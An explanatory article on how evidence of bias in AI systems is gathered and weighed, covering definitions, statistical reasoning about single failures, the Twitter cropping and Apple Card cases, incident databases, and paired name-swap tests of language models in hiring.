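# How evidence of bias in AI systems is gathered and what counts as enough to act on

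## What bias means and three kinds of evidence for it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased if it tends to treat people unfairly based on the group they belong to, or to produce unfairly worse results for one group than for another. The groups are usually those that discrimination law protects, such as women, ethnic minorities, older people and people with disabilities. The systems range from software that ranks job applications or compares faces to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and summarise. Companies, researchers, journalists and regulators gather different kinds of evidence of bias, such as a screenshot of an insulting answer, a table of error rates, or testimony from someone who lost work. They disagree about whether the evidence is enough to justify doing something about the system.

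Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "bias." Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 155 gave no working definition beyond a mathematical or technical one.

In statistics, bias means systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one that varies by up to a kilo either way is only imprecise, because its errors roughly cancel over a month. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but add that the statistical sense does not cover the full range of risks. Most obviously, it leaves out fairness. Software that predicts loan repayment accurately has no statistical bias, even if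 it rejects most applicants from a group that earlier lenders kept poor.

The social sense of "bias" includes fairness. Ghosh and Wilson trace this use in computing to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 applied the word to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Later definitions vary in wording more than in substance. *Bias by Design?* (2025), on AI in health care, finds no standard definition, but most definitions name a source of the bias, how it appears and the people it affects. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for people who examine AI systems, includes unequal representation as well as unequal treatment and outcomes, so it also covers systems that portray a group in a demeaning way.

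*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) points out that these definitions compare groups. It argues that the comparison misses other things worth knowing about language models, and that anyone who promises to remove bias should explain by whose standard. A single output contains no comparison. It can be evidence of bias, but bias is a tendency of the system, and seeing a tendency takes more than one case. A measured difference in how a system treats groups, or in how often it errs for each, is a disparity. Showing that a disparity is unfair requires a further argument about why it exists and whether anything justifies it.

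### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

A system treats people unequally when it decides the same case differently because of the person's group. Outcomes are unequal when groups fare differently, whatever the cause. US discrimination law has a near equivalent for each. Schwartz and colleagues define disparate treatment as a decision that treats someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact as a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The legal idea of disparate impact is narrower than unequal outcomes because it targets what *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) calls "unjustified disparities".

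Either can occur without the other. Suppose a hiring screener never reads an applicant's name or sex but takes off points for any gap of more than a year in a work history. A man and a woman with the same history get the same score, but fewer women get through because more women than men have taken time out to raise children. Now suppose a different screener takes five points off every application with a woman's name on it, and the women who apply are about five points stronger than the men. Both sexes get through at the same rate, so hiring records would not reveal that every woman scored lower than a man with an identical application would have. Detecting this penalty requires a paired test, which gives a system two inputs identical except for a sign of group membership. A paired test that swapped only names would find no difference in the first screener's scores.

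People disagree about whether unequal outcomes are wrong in themselves. Those who think they are argue that a neutral-looking rule can shut out a group as effectively as an open ban, and that software can pick up such a rule from old records without anyone intending it. Opponents argue that gaps have many causes outside an employer's control, and that liability for gaps pushes employers to hire by race. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the second view in June 2026, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The office concluded that federal guidelines on hiring are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. Its opinion concerns liability, and the way to measure a gap is the same whichever view prevails.

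The two ideas can also conflict in practice, because correcting an unequal outcome may mean taking account of group membership, which looks a lot like unequal treatment. *The Fair Lending Model* describes how some US lenders handle this worry by having one team build the lending model and a completely separate team check it for bias.

### Selection rates and errors

A hypothetical AI screener illustrates the basic measures. It reads 200 applications for one job and flags some for interview. We assume, unrealistically, that someone knows which applicants could do the job.

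| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged for interview | 50 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positives (flagged, but unable to do the job) | 10 | 5 |
| False negatives (passed over, but able to do the job) | 10 | 25 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which here is an interview. A false positive is a case the system flags when it should not, and a false negative is a case it fails to flag when it should. Error counts are more informative as rates. The screener passes over 25 of the 50 capable women, or half, but only 10 of the 50 capable men, or a fifth. It also flags twice as many incapable men as incapable women. These differences are all disparities in outcomes. We cannot tell from the table whether the screener responds to sex or to something correlated with it, such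 as a career break.

Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on what a flag leads to. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable person an interview. In criminal justice, false positives usually do more harm. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica examined a score meant to predict reoffending and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. In medicine, a false negative can do harm by missing an illness. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* reports that models researchers trained to detect anorexia from social media posts had a false-negative rate many times higher for women than for men.

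Selection rates are much easier to get than error rates. An employer that records applicants' sex can calculate the 50% and the 30% from its own files. To count false negatives, it would have to know how the people it rejected would have performed, and it almost never finds out.

### Three kinds of evidence

An isolated failure is a single bad output or decision, where nobody knows how often similar ones occur. A good system log can establish beyond reasonable dispute that the failure happened without showing how common such failures are.

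A systematic pattern is a disparity that recurs across many cases by more than chance would explain. Finding one means counting how often something happens and to whom, and the number of cases matters a great deal. If the invented screener's pool were only ten men and ten women, with five men and three women flagged, the selection rates would still be 50% and 30%. But a screener that picked eight of those twenty people at random would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. With the full 200 applicants, random picking would do so less than one time in a hundred. Under US hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a large gap may not count as adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a selection disparity that calls for scrutiny, if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

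Documented harm is an injury to identifiable people, established by records or testimony and traced to the use of a system. Ghosh and Wilson insist on distinguishing harm from bias. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) draws a related distinction, treating a disparity between groups as a sign of a hazard, or something that could lead to harm.

In real cases, the three kinds of evidence don't build on each other in order, with a bad output raising a suspicion, a pattern confirming it and a victim completing the proof.

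A study can find a pattern of bias without recording harm to anyone. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same dementia and poor mobility. Several language models then summarised both versions. Google's Gemma played down the women's needs. It used the word "complex", as in "complex medical history", 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on the same records. Because the clinical facts in each pair were identical, the differences in Gemma's summaries are strong evidence of bias in that model on this task. Rickman argues that such summaries could lead care managers to give women less help. That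 is plausible, but it is a prediction, because Rickman generated the summaries for research and did not observe anyone's care.

Pa Edrissa Manjang's case has a victim but no measured pattern. Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had to pass face-recognition checks to get work through the Uber Eats app. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" in his photographs. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which helped to pay for his discrimination claim, describes the case in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. He later got his access back, without a full explanation. The claim ended in a financial settlement before the final hearing, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was discriminatory or compared how often it failed for Black and white couriers.

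Microsoft, whose software ran the checks, had previously admitted that its face recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities, as BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* notes. This hints at a pattern, but a general admission is not a measurement of Uber's checks. Uber also disputed that the software was to blame, arguing that Manjang lost his access through human error, according to *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm BCLP. A documented harm needs good evidence of both the injury and its cause, and Manjang's suspension is better documented than the reason for it.

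An offensive output can come with neither a pattern nor a victim. Suppose an employee trying out a new chatbot asks for a joke about a wedding and gets back a slur against Roma people. The employee takes a screenshot and closes the window. Nobody else has read the joke, repeated the request or tried it with another group in place of the Roma. It is hard to name anyone the slur injured, since its only reader recognised it as a slur. Some scholars would still call it a harm. Ghosh and Wilson describe representational harm, in which unfair depictions may lead viewers to form negative stereotypes, and distinguish it from allocative harm, in which people lose opportunities or resources because of who they are. The objection would be a good one if the chatbot had told the joke to a million users. The screenshot is still useful because it gives a tester something definite to look for.

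One event can supply more than one kind of evidence. A wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match is both a failure and a documented harm, but it doesn't show how often the software mismatches people. A test on a police database could measure that without anyone being arrested. So a company that answers an injured person with "show us a pattern", or a researcher with "show us a victim", is asking for a different kind of fact than the person has offered, and establishing it may take different people and records. Measuring error rates and documenting harm are often done separately. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which surveyed people who examine AI systems, recommends including reports of real-world harm in those examinations.

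### The actions that evidence has to support

People gather this evidence in order to decide what to do about a system. A company, a customer, a regulator or a court has roughly six options, though not all of them have every one:

- investigate, by demanding records, running tests or commissioning an audit, which is a planned examination of a system by people other than those who built it
- warn users or the public about a suspected fault while the system stays in use
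- restrict the system, for example by keeping it out of certain decisions or having a person review every rejection
- suspend it until someone has found or ruled out the fault
- withdraw it for good
- penalise the company responsible, with a fine or an order to pay compensation

Companies sometimes withdraw a system without any known victim. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants. Outside pressure achieves less than one might expect. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) lists recalls, redesigns, restrictions, bans and moratoriums among the possible results of an audit, but describes them as fairly uncommon.

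A mistaken investigation wastes some staff time, while a mistaken withdrawal takes a useful system away from everyone who relied on it, and a mistaken penalty punishes a company that did nothing wrong. If regulators needed the same level of proof to open an investigation as to impose a penalty, a strict standard would block the investigations that produce such proof, and a loose one would let regulators fine a company over one screenshot.

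## What a single failure shows

A single failure usually comes to light because it surprised somebody. In September 2020 Twitter users posted pictures that each contained a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, and complained that the site's automatic preview kept the lighter face and cut out the other, as Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra recount in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur tweeted about the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs had launched with Apple that August. The bank had offered him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

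Both complaints made the news and prompted others like them. The Twitter complaint led to a company study that measured a racial disparity, and the Apple Card complaint led to an official investigation that found no unlawful discrimination. Readers could not have told from the tweets alone which complaint would lead to which finding.

People complain when a result is worse than they expected, so complainants are not a representative sample. The New York regulator found that almost everyone who wrote to it about the Apple Card had expected better because of earlier dealings with lenders. Most of them had good access to credit. Someone whom banks regularly turn down has less reason to be surprised by another refusal. People also need another result to compare with their own. Spouses can compare their credit limits, but a rejected job applicant rarely sees how the software scored anyone else.

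Journalists also find individual cases, and in these the disparity can be reversed. Within a week of the first Apple Card tweet, Fortune (2019) published an article by a reporter who had a $20,000 limit and whose husband, with a nearly identical credit score, got $7,500.

Adding up individual failures doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows the denominator, which is the total number of cases they came from. Millions of Americans applied for an Apple Card in its first few months, and a hundred complaints would be a far smaller share of that many applicants than of a thousand.

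Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing how many faces from each group were scanned. London's Metropolitan Police ran face recognition on 3.1 million images and counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people or members of other ethnic minorities, according to The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras 'more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people'* (2025). If ethnic minorities made up 80% of the faces, equal error rates would produce this same split. If they made up 40%, their error rate was six times everyone else's.

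### How far one failure should move an opinion

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is biased against group B. The system fails 10% of group B cases if it is biased and 1% if it isn't. The tester picks one group B case at random, and the system fails it.

Suppose that 100 of a thousand systems like this one are biased, and that each system is tested on one random case. If ten of the biased systems and nine of the 900 unbiased ones fail, the probability that a failed system is biased is 10/19, or about 53%.

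The general method, Bayes' theorem, multiplies the odds of bias before the test by a likelihood ratio. The odds before the test are 10% to 90%, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the system is biased, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system isn't. Here it is 10% divided by 1%, which is 10. The resulting odds are 10 to 9, which is 53% again.

So a failure in one randomly chosen case is strong evidence, taking the tester from mild suspicion to slightly better than even odds of bias. A second random failure would multiply the odds by ten again, to 100 to 9, or about 92%. If instead the next 30 random cases after the first failure all went well, the probability of bias would fall from 53% to about 6%.

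The calculation assumes that the case was chosen at random, and the cases that reach the public almost never are. If someone searched many outputs for a failure and posted the first one they found, the post shows only that those outputs included at least one failure. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of outputs, so a large enough set will almost certainly contain a failure whether or not the system is biased.

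| Outputs searched | Chance of finding a failure if biased | Chance if unbiased | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 4.8 | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00004 | 10% |

A screenshot of one failure tells the tester essentially nothing about bias if it came from a search of 1,000 outputs, because almost any system would produce at least one failure in that many. A biased system would have produced about 100 failures and an unbiased one about 10, so the tester could have distinguished them by counting the failures, but a single screenshot leaves out that count.

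The more people use a system, the less we can learn about it from a single viral failure. The worst result that any user gets is the one that spreads, even if nobody was deliberately looking for failures. If one couple in ten thousand got wildly different credit limits for reasons unrelated to sex, about ten couples in 100,000 would have a startling story to tell.

Some failures are evidence of bias even when it takes a long search to find them, because an unbiased system would hardly ever produce them. One example is a rejection letter that gives the applicant's age as the reason. If a biased system writes such a letter in 10% of cases and an unbiased one in 0.01%, finding one in a single random draw multiplies the odds of bias by 1,000 and raises a 10% probability to 99%. If someone had searched 1,000 letters to find it, the probability would still rise to about 54%. The strength of the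 evidence depends on how rare the failure would be without bias, not on how offensive it looks.

All these rates are assumptions, and in practice people argue about them. The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that the system fails 10% of cases from every group. A failure in group B is just as likely under that hypothesis as under bias, so no number of group B failures can distinguish the two without results from group A.

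### Checks that turn an anecdote into a lead

The easiest check is to run the same input again. This requires the full input, but a screenshot may show only the end of a conversation. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors of that database, a public archive of AI failures, to avoid screenshots whose origin can't be traced, where possible. They also warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name.

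Anyone trying to reproduce a failure should record the date, the exact model version, everything the user entered beforehand, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Without those details, a failure that won't recur is hard to interpret, because the screenshot may be fake or the company may have fixed the fault. In the Apple Card case, a co-founder of Apple tweeted the same complaint about his wife's limit, and within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. Anyone who repeated either comparison after that would have found no gap.

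One rerun isn't enough for a language model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose testers take the chatbot that answered a request for a wedding joke with a slur against Roma people, repeat the request 300 times and never see the slur again. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 runs without the slur would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, the conventional point at which statisticians stop treating a rate as plausible.

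By a shortcut called the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* runs with no failures. The three comes from setting the chance of *n* clean runs at a failure rate of *p*, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. For small *p*, that chance is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Twenty clean runs, about as many as a tester in a hurry will do by hand, leave a rate of roughly 14% possible. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 slurs from a chatbot that gets a million such requests.

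The bound applies only to the prompt and settings that the testers used, so it doesn't cover jokes about funerals or the same joke in Romanian.

Twitter's cropping tool always cropped the same picture in the same way, so users would have learned nothing by rerunning it on one picture. To learn how often it favored one group, they needed to test many different pictures.

The next check is to change only the group named in the prompt and compare the responses. A chatbot that insults whichever group the user mentions has a serious fault, but it may not be bias against the Roma. A quick swap is enough to see whether the failure is worth investigating further, and a full paired test repeats the swap across many inputs. At every stage, testers should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. If someone keeps trying prompts until one fails and then reports only that prompt, the evidence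 belongs in the bottom row of the table.

### Twitter's cropping tool

During the first wave of complaints, one Twitter user pointed out that a single example couldn't establish a systematic disparity. Another ran 92 trials with standardised photographs of faces on a white background. In that test the tool favoured Black faces over white ones, the opposite of the complaint.

The company had also tested the tool before launch. The tool predicted where a person would look first, called the most salient point, and centred the crop there. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company put two faces from different groups into one image, noted which face contained the most salient point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. It found no racial or gender bias. But 200 trials give a margin of error of about seven percentage points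 either way. If the tool chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would miss the difference about four times in five.

The larger study by Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, used photographs of celebrities whose sex and ethnicity were on public record. For each pairing of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded where the most salient point fell. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which cut the margin of error to one point. With no preference, each group would win 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), published on 19 May, gave the results:

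- white people over Black people: 4 points above an even split
- white women over Black women: 7 points
- white men over Black men: 2 points
- women over men: 8 points

The complaints about race were therefore right about the direction of the bias, though the preference was much weaker than a run of tweeted examples might suggest. The complaints about sex were wrong. Users had posted cases in which the tool chose men over women, but on average it favored women. Others had accused it of cropping to women's bodies instead of their faces. The researchers examined 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and the crop missed the head in at most three of each. Those crops landed on things like the number on a sports shirt, for both sexes.

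The one-point margin accounts only for random sampling from a fixed collection, which contained just 213 photographs of white women, all of them celebrities. A different collection could give a different result. When the researchers scored each photograph on its own instead of joined to another, the preference among men switched to Black men and the preference for white women shrank. They suspect contrast is the reason, because light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the photographs. They call this speculative, but it would explain why the test with white backgrounds gave the opposite result.

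Twitter had said in October 2020, before the larger study, that it would rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began testing a display that showed standard photographs in full, and by the time it published the study's results in May, it had released the change to everyone on its phone apps. Yee and colleagues recommended removing saliency-based cropping partly because users had no say in how the site presented them, a problem that even a perfectly even-handed cropping tool would have had. So the case doesn't show that a four-point disparity is enough to get a system withdrawn.

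After Twitter published its code, outside researchers found that the tool also tended to pass over people who had white or grey hair, wore headscarves or used wheelchairs, as Collier reported in *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (2021).

### The Apple Card

Fortune reported that New York's regulator had opened an investigation by Saturday afternoon, two days after the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson's first tweet about the Apple Card. His comparison seemed like a good one. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called the thread "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit".

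A husband and wife differ in more than sex, even if they share a bank account. The regulator found that the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Lenders may lawfully take such differences into account, and many of the complainants did not know that lenders do this.

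To look for a pattern, the regulator obtained Goldman Sachs's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. It used regression, a statistical method, to compare outcomes for men and women after allowing for other differences between them. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator also read several thousand pages of records and found no policy of giving women lower limits. It asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, and in every case the bank identified lawful factors such as income, debt or missed payments.

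This is strong evidence against the accusation in the tweets, that the card gave women less credit than equally creditworthy men. It is weaker evidence against a broader accusation. The regulator called the outcomes similar without publishing a figure for any remaining difference. Comparing people with equivalent credit records also can't reveal unfairness in how they got those records. The regulator acknowledged this, writing that credit scores can reflect a history of racial and sex discrimination even when a lender uses them lawfully.

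The complaint still revealed real faults, though not the one alleged. Customer service staff could not explain the limits, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period within days of the tweets.

### What incident databases can support

Both complaints are in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and from its own editors. It held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). By the end of July 2026 its incident numbering had reached 1,618, with 148 incidents added in three months (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

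Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 rules, an incident must be a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did, and at least one source must support the essential facts. Errors confined to testing don't normally qualify, and neither does a wrong answer that nobody relied on, so the Roma joke probably wouldn't qualify. A study that finds a pattern without identifying particular events counts as an "issue" instead. Rickman's finding that a language model played down women's care needs would therefore not count as an incident, although it is far better evidence of bias than most anecdotes.

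Editors can depart from these defaults. One incident, involving British police face recognition, rests on press reports of a laboratory test. One of these reports, The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), quotes police and crime commissioners as saying there was no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case.

The editors of the AI Incident Database record allegations and do not rule on them. The title of *Incident 92*, the Apple Card complaint, describes the algorithm as having "allegedly" discriminated, but one of the annotations below presents the bias as fact: "there was a gender bias in the rates and credit limits". The entry includes six press and academic articles but not the regulator's report. Counting Incident 92 as a confirmed case of bias would be a mistake.

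Different rules for counting incidents produce very different totals. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news stories automatically, listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. Its entries that week included a US Federal Reserve survey on financial risk and a military robot company that had failed to pay its staff.

Even under fixed rules, a rising count of incidents is hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the count depends on how often systems do harm, how much people use them and how readily anyone reports the results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The editors' interests also affect the count. The latest batch contains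 a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton looked for older local stories there.

Incident databases are especially likely to miss biased decisions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported cases and over-represent large English-speaking companies. Atherton and McGregor add that harms inside private organisations, or in the ordinary course of administration, may be under-represented. Most hiring, lending and benefits decisions are made in these settings. A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), excludes most systems that make such decisions by design and warns against using it for general claims about automated discrimination.

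Mengesha and colleagues treat a database count as a lower bound because true harm can't be less than the harm already on record. This is right for harms that happened, but Incident 92 shows that an entry doesn't guarantee that one did. Entries also vary in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the later entries described large numbers of users.

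A database can show that a kind of failure has happened. If a vendor insists that its face-matching software has never led to a wrongful arrest, one well-sourced entry is enough to refute that claim. The entries also lead investigators to court filings and earlier complaints, and can show that a company had warning of a problem.

Calculating a failure rate requires records of use as well as failures. Self-driving cars are a rare case where both exist. California requires companies testing them to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven, which Abraham and colleagues used to calculate incidents per mile. No comparable public record exists for most AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems but doesn't oblige the authorities to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier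 AI and a New York law due to take effect in 2027 apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so neither would cover a biased hiring tool.

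## Controlled tests that change only the person's group

The spouses in the couples who complained about the Apple Card differed in more than sex. A paired test avoids this problem by using invented applicants who differ only in a sign of their group, such as a name.

Economists first used this method on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under distinctively white or distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the distinctively white names got about 50% more callbacks, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and again found a gap in favour of distinctively white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* puts that gap at 1.6 points after allowing for differences between employers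 and occupations, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1.

An employer who got the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so experiments on employers have to compare averages across different applications. Because a language model can handle each request with no memory of the last one, a tester can submit the same application under both names and compare the two decisions directly.

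### The steps of a paired test

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models in this way:

1. **Base profiles.** They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four applicants for each, with schools, grades and previous jobs that suited the area and industry.
2. **Group signal.** They made two copies of each applicant and gave one a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name, using name lists from the experiments on employers.
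3. **Prompt.** They told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The wording never changed, and they set the temperature to zero to keep the model's answers from varying at random.
4. **Repeated pairs.** Four pairs for each of 6,006 advertisements made 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 decisions from each model. The model saw one application at a time.
5. **Decision.** They recorded the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and left out replies with neither.
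6. **Gap.** They subtracted the callback rate for Black-coded names from the rate for White-coded names.

### Telling a gap from chance

The oldest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, made the same decision on both applications in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it called back only the applicant with the White-coded name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

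Pairs with matching decisions add nothing to the gap, because they give each group one callback or none. We therefore test whether the 1,396 split pairs could have divided 953 to 443 by chance. If the racial signal made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and we would expect about 698 in each direction. The standard deviation of the number of heads in *n* tosses is √*n*/2, which here is 18.7. The actual count of 953 is 255 above expected, or 13.6 standard deviations.

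McNemar's test is this comparison, squared. Call the two counts *b* and *c*. The distance from an even split is (*b* − *c*)/2, and the standard deviation is √(*b* + *c*)/2. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Gao and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and practically never a value as high as 186.

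Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Google's Gemma-4-31B split 193 to 354, a gap of 0.67 points in favour of Black-coded names, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. If the testers had given the two groups different applications, the margin would have been about 0.9 points, too wide for the test to detect the gap.

A gap can be certainly real and still be small. GPT-3.5-turbo called back about 92% of applicants with White-coded names and 90% of those with Black-coded names. The difference looks bigger in the rejection rates, roughly 8% and 10%, because applicants with Black-coded names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Gao and colleagues note that the model's gap of 2.12 percentage points exceeds the 1.6 points found among employers. But the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so a 3.2-point gap meant 50%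 more callbacks for White-coded names, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo called back about nine in ten, so its gap meant about 2% more.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advertisement supplied four of them. If something about an advertisement leads the model to show a preference in one pair, it may do the same in the other three. In the extreme case, where all four always agreed, the study would have 6,006 independent results instead of 24,024, and the margin of error would double.

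To allow for this clustering, Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their own set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all the pairs as independent gives almost exactly the same range, so this kind of clustering made little difference.

Clustering by name might have mattered more. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used 36 founders' names to test how language models choose startups to fund, then repeated the test a year later. One model's preference for French names had vanished. The change was highly significant when Facchini counted each of the thousands of requests separately, but not when each name counted as one observation, because only six of the names were French. Gao and colleagues allowed for clustering by advertisement but not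 by name, so their margins of error are more informative about how the same names would fare with new advertisements than about how new names would fare.

### Fourteen tests at once

Testing many models also makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test of an unbiased model has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating bias. With fourteen independent tests of unbiased models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

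The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the result for each of the fourteen models has to meet a threshold of 0.36%. The results for Gemini-2.5-flash (4.1%) and Grok-4.1-fast (1.9%) would have counted as significant alone, but they don't meet the stricter threshold.

| Model | Only White-coded name called back | Only Black-coded name called back | Gap in points (+ favours White-coded names) | Significant after correction |
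|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | No |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | No |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | No |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | Yes |
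| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | Yes |

The thirteen models in the table other than GPT-3.5-turbo all date from 2024 or later. Seven of them significantly favoured Black-coded names, and none significantly favoured White-coded names. The results for sex are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while nine of the twelve later models with results favoured women after correction, by up to 5.80 points.

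Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training companies use to align models with human preferences first pushed the models past neutral and then brought them closer to it. That would fit the results, but the study did not compare any model before and after such training. It also included only one model from before 2024, so the evidence for a reversal is much weaker for that period.

GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the instructions were the same and the applicants were built in the same way. This unexplained 32-percentage-point difference is far larger than any gap between groups in the study.

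### A test that found no gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care most urgently). They presented each of twelve applicants or patients per field under 40 names, covering men and women from four racial and ethnic groups. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four cases at a time, with ties allowed.

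The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings instead of the chance of having any. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance. The threshold is 5%/36, or about 0.14%, for the first result, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. Any result that meets its threshold counts as a finding, along with every result ranked above it.

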